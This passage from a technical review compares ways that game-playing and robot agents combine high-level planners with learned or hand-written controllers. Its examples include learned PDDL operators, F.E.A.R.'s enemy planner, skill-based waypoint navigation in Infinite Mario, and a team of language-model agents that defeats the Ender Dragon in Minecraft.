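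PoE-World's results in the table also come from this shared planner. PoE-World's own planner uses breadth-first search and didn't finish an attempt in the time allowed. Dong and colleagues give that limit as one hour in one place and eight hours in another. Because the planner is shared, the table compares predictions rather than complete systems.

### Rules that a classical planner can use

FF and similar planners need operators, not a Python simulator. TheoryCoder-2, the system that Ahmed, Irie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Abstractions for Hierarchical Planning in Program-Synthesis Agents*, describe, writes both kinds of model. Its input is a text description of the objects, and it works like this:

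1. A language model writes PDDL operators, such as picking up a key, and Python functions that check whether their facts are true.
2. It also writes a Python model of what each key press does, and revises the model when predictions fail.
3. Fast Downward finds a sequence of operators that reaches the goal.
4. For each operator, a breadth-first search in the Python model finds the key presses that bring about its effects.

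Ahmed and colleagues tested the system on grid games, including Sokoban. In one series of levels, it learned operators for picking up keys and unlocking doors, using about 42,000 tokens. It then reused those operators in three larger levels, using about 2,000 to 2,500 tokens for each. It solved two of the three, and no competing method solved both. Across all the games, it used 121,529 tokens, compared with 437,719 for WorldCoder.

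The functions that check facts were fragile. When the input used different names for open and closed doors, the language model wrote a check that assumed open doors would disappear from the list. Ahmed and colleagues also say that continuous motion and collisions would bring new difficulties. Mario has a lot of both.

Benyamin, Mordoch and colleagues, in *Model Learning to Solve Minecraft Tasks*, learned numeric PDDL without a language model. Their task was to make a wooden pogo stick in a field with five trees and a crafting table. The input was a symbolic record of the state before and after each action. For every action, the learning method does three things:

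- It works out the true-or-false preconditions and effects from the recorded states.
- It finds the range of numbers for which the action has worked. If the player has made planks with between one and five logs, the learned action requires between one and five. For several numbers at once, it uses the smallest convex shape that contains all the recorded values.
- It fits a linear formula to each number that changes, such as one log fewer and four planks more.

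The model may therefore rule out an action that would have worked, but under the method's assumptions, any plan it allows will also work in the game. ENHSP, the numeric planner that struggled with the larger Minecraft benchmark, then finds the plan. Benyamin and colleagues report that their program was the only one to solve all the test problems, and that the reinforcement learning programs solved none.

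They had simplified the game considerably. The player teleports to trees, and collecting, crafting or placing something takes a single action. Their most compact description leaves out locations and only counts items.

The linear formulas would suit Mario's free flight well. In medovina's version of the physics, each tick of flight multiplies his speed by a constant and adds another constant, so a few recorded ticks would be enough to recover the formula. The preconditions would be harder to learn, because a convex shape around every recorded mid-air position would also include the platforms between them, and the planner would let Mario fly through solid ground.

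### Code compared with neural networks

The clearest advantage of code is how little play it needs.

| System | Input | Recorded play |
|---|---|---|
| Guzdial and colleagues, Mario | Video and a sprite sheet | 1,569 frames |
| Summerville and colleagues, Mario's jump | Buttons, positions and contacts | 3,772 frames |
| PoE-World, Montezuma's Revenge | Object lists | Under 1,000 frames, then up to 3,000 steps |
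| LeMario, Mario (neural) | Images and buttons | 737,134 frames |

The systems learned different things, so the numbers are only a rough guide to the difference in scale. For the first three, much of the visual processing was also done beforehand. The language model behind PoE-World had also trained on a vast amount of text, which probably included descriptions of Montezuma's Revenge.

Exact rules also stay accurate over long sequences, but an approximate rule can lose accuracy as quickly as a neural network. For example, ten frames into a running jump, the learned automaton puts Mario about 9 pixels too low.

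Random events cause the most trouble for programs that predict a single outcome. *Automated Game Design via Conceptual Expansion* (2018) adapted the Mario rule learner to other games and had to add a special "Random" fact for enemies that behave unpredictably. Without it, the program would have learned many rules to explain chance events. Mind-Studio's programs can't represent random movement either, so an action that looks safe may fail. PoE-World and OneLife avoid this by predicting probabilities, but a planner then has to consider several possible results of each action. Even in the competition version of Mario, an enemy with a hidden timer may look random to a program that receives only its position.

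Search speed depends on how the code is organised. Baumgarten's copy of the game engine was fast enough to search during play, while PoE-World has to combine the predictions of many programs at every step. Mind-Studio's tests took about 7 seconds for 300 decisions, or 23 milliseconds each, presumably excluding the language model's running time. That would fit within Mario's 40-millisecond limit, but only if the planner were much faster than a language model.

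## Can a planner choose goals while a learned controller carries them out?

A planner can decide where Mario should go next and leave the button presses to a learned controller. In a 2017 experiment, this combination reached 97.1% of its goals in maze-like levels of Infinite Mario, where Baumgarten's A* program often got permanently stuck. But the levels had no enemies. Similar systems for robots also still need people to define the facts or label the training data.

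REALM, the two-level width search and TheoryCoder-2 also chose an intermediate goal, but then searched for the individual actions that would reach it. A learned controller doesn't need that search, but it sometimes fails to do what the plan requires, so the planner has to allow for failures.

### Planners with hand-written controllers

Fikes and Nilsson wrote STRIPS for the robot Shakey. STRIPS planned each push as a single step, and a hand-written routine turned that step into motor commands.

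The 2005 shooting game F.E.A.R. used a similar division for its enemies. Orkin (2006) explains in *Three States and a Plan* that a character in the game only moves to a place or plays an animation. Taking cover, for example, means running to a position and then playing a ducking animation. In the studio's earlier games, programmers wrote rules for every switch between behaviours, and the rules became unmanageable. In F.E.A.R., a planner chooses a sequence of actions, and each action gives the lower level a destination or an animation to play.

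The actions work much like STRIPS operators. Attacking requires a loaded weapon and reloading provides one, so a character with an empty gun can plan to reload and then attack. In one demonstration, Orkin gave a soldier, an assassin and a rat the same two goals, to patrol and to kill the player. The soldier fired a gun, and the assassin jumped down from a wall and punched. The rat had no attack action, so the planner found no way to kill the player and the rat kept patrolling.

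Orkin changed STRIPS in four ways to make it practical for a game:

- Each action has a cost, and A* looks for the cheapest plan.
- A short, fixed list of variables replaces the add and delete lists. It has room for one weapon and one target, which other code selects beforehand.
- An action can run ordinary code to check a condition, such as whether there is a safe escape route. The game does this only when it needs the answer, because finding a route is slow.
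- Effects take time. Starting an action sets the character moving, and the next action waits until it has finished.

The planner also handles failed actions. If the player holds a door shut, the character tries the door, records that it is blocked and plans again. It may kick the door and, if that fails too, dive through a window. A blocked door delays the character by only a few seconds, whereas a failed jump often kills Mario.

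F.E.A.R. shows that a STRIPS-like planner can run in a commercial action game when its steps are as large as "reload" or "run to cover". Programmers still had to write every action, and the game engine supplied the facts the planner used.

### When one skill can follow another

A skill is a controller that runs for many steps to achieve one goal. Its definition specifies the states in which it can start, the policy that chooses its actions, and the condition under which it stops. For example, the skill "reach platform 2" might start only when Mario is on platform 1 and stop once he is standing on platform 2.

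Earlier systems learned facts from images and then looked for operators to go with them. Konidaris, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez (2018), in *From Skills to Symbols*, start with the skills and work out which facts a planner needs to combine them. They treat a fact as a name for a set of detailed states and a test for whether the current state is in that set.

Suppose that Z is the set of states in which Mario might begin, and that I₁ and I₂ are the sets of states in which two skills can start. Let Z₁ contain every state in which the first skill might leave him. He can be certain of carrying out both skills in turn if, and only if,

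Z ⊆ I₁ and Z₁ ⊆ I₂

The symbol ⊆ means that every member of the first set also belongs to the second. For a longer plan, the planner repeats the check after each skill, so it needs facts about where each skill can start and end. Konidaris and colleagues proved that these facts are both sufficient and necessary for checking any plan correctly. They had presented the central idea earlier in *Constructing Symbolic Representations for High-Level Planning*.

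Suppose that platform 2 in a Mario level is 80 pixels long and 150 pixels from platform 3. In medovina's version of the game, a full jump from a standstill covers about 109 pixels, even if the player holds the sprint button. Mario therefore needs a run-up of nearly 30 pixels to clear the gap, so "reach platform 3" can start only if he is standing on the first 50 pixels of platform 2.

The planner can safely follow "reach platform 2" with "jump the gap" if the first skill always leaves Mario between 20 and 40 pixels from the platform's left edge. If it can leave him anywhere between 20 and 70 pixels, the plan will only work sometimes. If he lands at 65 pixels, for example, he has too little room to run and falls into the gap.

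A planner that used only the fact On(Mario, platform 2) would miss this problem. The fact is true after every landing, so the plan looks valid, but it fails whenever Mario lands too far to the right. If all landing points between 20 and 70 pixels were equally likely, the plan would fail 40% of the time.

To repair the plan, a person could add a skill that walks Mario back to the left edge from anywhere on the platform. The program could also split "reach platform 2" into separate skills for short and long landings. Konidaris and colleagues similarly split a skill that walks a robot through whichever door it faces, because the result depends on the door. They also extend their method to probabilities, so a planner can compare a plan that works 60% of the time with one that works 95%.

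Planning is simplest when a skill's possible end states don't depend on where it started. The planner can then build a graph with one node for each skill and an arrow from each skill to any that can safely follow it. Once it has the graph, it can plan without looking at the detailed states again. But it can only plan for goals that some skill is certain to achieve. For example, it can't plan to reach a particular coin unless some skill always ends with Mario touching it.

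Other skills change some variables and leave the rest alone, as when a robot moves one bottle in a room full of objects. Konidaris and colleagues show how to turn such skills into PDDL. In a simulated playroom with a 33-dimensional state, an ordinary planner then found a solution in a few milliseconds. They also built a robot that learned its own facts from its sensors, including whether a cupboard door was open, and used them to plan how to fetch a bottle.

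Mario's skills fit this description less well. While he jumps to platform 2, the Goombas keep walking and the clock keeps running, so the skill doesn't leave everything else unchanged. Whether he can start the next jump may depend on where a Goomba is when he lands.

### Choosing waypoints in Infinite Mario

Dann, Zambetta and Thangarajah, in *Real-Time Navigation in Classical Platform Games via Skill Reuse*, tested this kind of planning in Infinite Mario in 2017. They wanted Mario to reach items that lay behind obstacles, where heading straight for the target leads to a dead end. Their program has three parts:

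1. **A movement skill.** A small network learns to move Mario to any nearby tile, up to five tiles away. It receives his speed, his exact position within a tile, the target and the positions of nearby bricks.
2. **A success estimate.** Another network predicts how likely the skill is to reach a given tile within five seconds. It should learn, for example, that Mario can't run through a wall.
3. **A planner.** The planner treats the tiles on the screen as points on a map and finds the sequence of moves most likely to succeed. It ignores tiles in mid-air and inside walls.

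The planner uses Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard method for finding shortest routes. It assigns the length −log p to a move with success probability p, so adding lengths is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. Three moves that each succeed 90% of the time have a 73% chance of all succeeding, so the planner chooses them over a single move with a 60% chance.

The planner uses Mario's actual position and speed for the first move. For every later move, it assumes that he starts from a standstill in the exact centre of a tile. This replaces the set of possible landing states with a single state, the same shortcut that fails in the 150-pixel gap example. Dann and colleagues argue that small differences in where a move begins usually don't matter much. If a move goes wrong, the program can plan again.

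The skill-based planner was tested on 10,000 randomly generated problems, with the goal 9 to 11 tiles away and no enemies. It was compared with a version of Baumgarten's A* program changed to head for the goal instead of the right edge of the screen. A* reached more goals in the first few seconds because it had the exact game engine and found nearly perfect routes. But when its estimate led it into a dead end, it never got out, and by the 15-second limit it had reached far fewer goals than the skill-based planner.

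The planner's advantage is that each of its steps can cover many frames. Fifteen seconds of play is about 360 frames, and a frame-by-frame search needs a lot of streamlining to look even a few seconds ahead. The skill-based planner considers a handful of moves, however many frames each one takes. In a shorter paper on the same work, *Reusing Skills for First-Time Solution of Navigation Tasks in Platform Videogames*, Dann and colleagues say they aim to find, in real time, plans that span hundreds of frames.

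They also compared two ways of training the movement skill. The flexible version was rewarded only for reaching its target, and could take a roundabout route. The direct version was rewarded for getting closer to its target and gave little weight to later rewards, so it mostly learned simple runs and jumps.

| Movement skill | Training targets reached | Goals reached with the planner |
|---|---|---|
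| Flexible | About 95% | 90.0% |
| Direct | 77% | 97.1% |

The weaker skill worked better with the planner. It could make only simple moves, so the second network could more easily predict which ones would succeed, and the planner could break a complicated route into several of them. A controller that performs better on its own therefore isn't always better to plan with.

When the program replanned at every opportunity, it reached only 57.2% of its goals. Several routes often had almost the same chance of success, so a small change in Mario's position changed which one ranked first, and he kept switching direction without getting anywhere. Replanning only when the next tile was out of range raised the result to 85.4%. The best version also replanned when the estimated chance of completing the current move fell to a fifth of its original value.

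The program used no simulator while it played, but it needed a lot of training. The movement skill took 200 million frames and the success estimate took 800 million, equivalent to about three months and a year of play at normal speed, respectively. The program could then solve new mazes without further training. The tests still left out much of what makes Mario difficult, because only Mario moved and the relevant part of the level was always in view.

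### Symbolic plans for robot arms

Robotics researchers have gone further in combining learned control with a planner's facts. *Learning Bilevel Policies over Symbolic World Models for Long-Horizon Planning* (Chen, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) presents BISON, which learns both levels of its policy from demonstrations. People supply the facts, the operators and a function that determines which facts are true at each moment.

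BISON doesn't search for a plan. It learns rules by working backwards through each demonstration. If g is a set of facts to achieve and a is the action that came last, the facts that had to hold beforehand are

(g − Add(a)) ∪ Pre(a)

where Pre(a) contains the action's preconditions. This works as long as the action doesn't delete anything in g. Suppose that a robot fetches a cup and puts it on a shelf. Working backwards gives four rules, in this order of priority:

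1. If the robot is holding the cup at the shelf, put it down.
2. If it is holding the cup somewhere else, go to the shelf.
3. If its hand is empty and it is next to the cup, pick the cup up.
4. If its hand is empty and it is somewhere else, go to the cup.

BISON then replaces "cup" and "shelf" with variables, so the same rules work for any number of objects. At each moment, it applies the first rule that fits. A network with fewer than 33,000 adjustable weights turns the chosen action into arm movements.

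Chen and colleagues trained BISON on tasks with three objects and tested it with one to ten, in eight simulated environments. In some of these, objects moved to new places at random or the robot couldn't see everything it needed. BISON succeeded 79% of the time on average, and between 54% and 99% in individual environments. When the researchers tested only the rules, without the arm movements, BISON solved problems with 10,000 blocks in a few seconds, while LAMA struggled with a few hundred.

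Most of BISON's failures happened in the arm movements. A small error put the arm in a position that the demonstrations didn't cover, and the network then made further errors. Chen and colleagues define a high-level solution as safe to use if there is a controller whose every step either leaves the facts unchanged or changes them in a way the solution allows. A jump that drops Mario into a gap breaks this condition, because the plan contains no such state.

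The researchers also tested SmolVLA, a vision-language-action model (VLA) that produces movements directly from camera images and a written instruction. SmolVLA didn't complete any tasks, but the comparison was uneven because BISON received processed information about the objects, while SmolVLA had to work from images.

*The Price Is Not Right* (Duggan, Lorang and colleagues, 2026) made a fairer comparison, in which both systems used the same two cameras. A simulated arm had to play a version of the Towers of Hanoi with blocks, moving a tower to another place without putting a larger block on a smaller one. The planning system learned PDDL operators from 50 demonstrations of single stacking moves. A version of FF found the plan, and a separate learned policy carried out each kind of action. The VLA, π0, trained on 300 demonstrations, half of them complete games.

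| | Planner and learned skills | VLA alone | VLA given a correct plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| One move | 99% | 87% | 59.6% |
| Three blocks (7 moves) | 95% | 34% | 0% |
| Four blocks (15 moves) | 78% | 0% | 0% |
| Training time | 34 minutes | 40 hours | 40 hours |
| Training energy | 0.85 MJ | 68.5 MJ | 64.9 MJ |

Much of the difference on three blocks probably comes from control rather than planning. If every move had an independent 87% chance of success, seven in a row would succeed about 38% of the time, close to the 34% the VLA achieved. The same calculation gives 93% for the planning system and 3% for the VLA with a correct plan. The correct plan was little help because the VLA using it failed on two moves out of five.

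Planning helped in the four-block game, which no system had trained on. The planner found a longer plan with the operators it already had, while both versions of the VLA appeared to repeat the movements for three blocks.

Duggan and colleagues chose a task with exact rules, which suits a planner, and tested only one VLA. Their planning system also needed people to label the transitions between states in its demonstrations. They also tried GPT-5 as the planner, showing it pictures of the start and the goal. It gave an optimal plan 84% of the time but took about a minute to answer.

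### Subgoals inside a neural model

The upper level can also work with learned vectors instead of named facts. In Director (Hafner et al., 2022), one policy chooses a latent state as a subgoal and another tries to reach it over a fixed number of steps. In *Temporally Abstract Bisimulation in Learned World Models*, Huang, Freed and Choset (2026) point out that Director's world model still predicts only one step at a time and is trained without regard to the two levels. Its latent state therefore has to describe everything that matters for the next step, even when the upper level's choices concern a much longer period.

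Huang and colleagues train the skills and the model together. Their argument is that longer skills let the planner keep track of less. A driver who plans each turn has to know which lane the car is in, while a driver who plans only to "go to the shop" can leave lanes to the skill. In their method, two situations count as the same state for the planner if they meet three conditions:

- The same skills are available.
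- Each skill earns the same reward on average.
- Each skill has the same chance of leading to each of the planner's other states.

They proved that two situations that count as the same for a set of short skills also count as the same for longer skills made by joining the short ones. The planner therefore needs no more states for the longer skills than for the short ones.

In one test, a simulated four-legged robot had to walk through a maze. With skills lasting 5 steps, one version of the planner's state carried up to 121 bits of information, and a probe could use it to explain 90% of the variation in the robot's position. With skills lasting 20 steps, another version carried only 56 bits, but a probe could explain 98% of the variation. The state used with the longer skills kept the robot's position and dropped details such as joint speeds.

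Huang and colleagues' planner uses the cross-entropy method, like LeWorldModel's, but samples sequences of skills instead of sequences of single actions. With 20-step skills, it can plan 80 steps ahead using four predictions. On six navigation and manipulation tasks, it reached its goals 60.0% of the time on average. HIQL, which also has two levels but doesn't use a world model, averaged 71.3%. The planner did better than HIQL on three of the six tasks, but much worse on most of the tasks with complicated walking robots.

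LeMario could look only 25 frames ahead, so longer skills address one of its main problems. But the skills in these experiments all last a fixed number of steps, which suits walking better than jumping. A 20-frame skill could end while Mario was still rising, so the planner would still need his speed. The theory allows skills of different lengths, so a skill could end when he lands.

### Four agents and the Ender Dragon

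In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported a much longer task that combined high-level decisions with ready-made control. In *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026) placed four AI agents in a new Minecraft world and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon, the game's final boss. The agents succeeded after 27 hours and 14 minutes, during which they wrote 2,783 programs and died 605 times.

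The agents played through Mineflayer, an open-source library that lets a program read a player's position, health, inventory and surroundings, so they neither saw the screen nor pressed keys. Mineflayer also provides basic actions such as digging, crafting, attacking and walking to a point, and an add-on finds routes around obstacles. An agent would write a short program, for example to walk somewhere and mine all the iron ore within 16 blocks, then read the text it returned and write the next program.

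While a program runs, it controls the player at the game's own speed, which avoids the delay that makes language models poor at live games. Half of the programs ran for more than 33.5 seconds. But each player had a program running only about 40% of the time. For the rest, the agent was reading results, thinking or writing code while the game continued.

The task has 13 main steps, each dependent on earlier ones. The agents must make iron tools, open a portal to a dangerous region called the Nether, collect materials there and use them to find and open another portal, which leads to the dragon. Nobody gave the agents this list or told them how to divide the work. They assigned themselves roles through the game's chat and kept shared notes on places, dangers and faults in their tools.

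Some of the agents' plans required several steps of reasoning. To find the second portal, one agent threw two magical eyes that fly towards it, recorded their paths and calculated where the lines crossed. Its estimate was 43 metres from the portal room, which was more than a kilometre from the agents' base. The dragon took much longer. It killed the players 69 times, and about 21 hours had passed before an agent worked out that crystals on top of ten pillars kept healing it. The team then climbed the pillars on stacks of dirt and destroyed the crystals.

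The agents also extended their own skills by writing 42 helper functions that stayed available between programs, including one that kept a player afloat in water. After 19 minutes, one agent reported a fix for a fault in the crafting command, and all four agents used it, in 655 programs altogether.

The run is strong evidence that language models can pursue a goal through thousands of dependent steps. It is much weaker evidence about precise control, because the interface handled the hardest parts of perception and movement. Mineflayer gave the agents the exact position of every nearby block, including those behind solid rock, and the dragon's internal state. Faldor and colleagues say that playing from the screen with a keyboard and mouse is still much harder. They also note that the model had already learned a lot about Minecraft from its training data, that they used the Easy setting, and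 that a single run can't show how reliable the method is.

Players can also recover from mistakes in Minecraft. A player who dies comes back, and teammates can often retrieve the lost items. When one player drowned carrying all 12 eyes needed to open the portal, another collected them with two and a half minutes to spare. Each player died about once every 11 minutes, which would end most games of Mario very quickly.

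### What people still supply

These systems have automated different parts of the work.

| System | What chooses the steps | What carries them out | What people supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| F.E.A.R. | A STRIPS-like planner | Hand-written movement and animation | Facts, actions and controllers |
| Dann and colleagues, Mario | A route planner | A learned movement skill | The tile grid and the choice of possible waypoints |
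| BISON | Learned rules | A learned network | Facts, operators, a way to read the facts, and demonstrations |
| Duggan and colleagues | A version of FF | Learned skills | Demonstrations and labels for them |
| Huang and colleagues | Search in a learned model | Learned skills | Recorded movements, exact state readings and the skill length |
| Faldor and colleagues, Minecraft | Language models | Programs that the models write | An interface with exact information and basic actions |

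Mario has no standard library like Mineflayer that provides a command for jumping to a given platform. The movement skill that Dann and colleagues trained comes closest, but it would need to handle enemies, and its success estimate would have to account for where those enemies will be when Mario lands.
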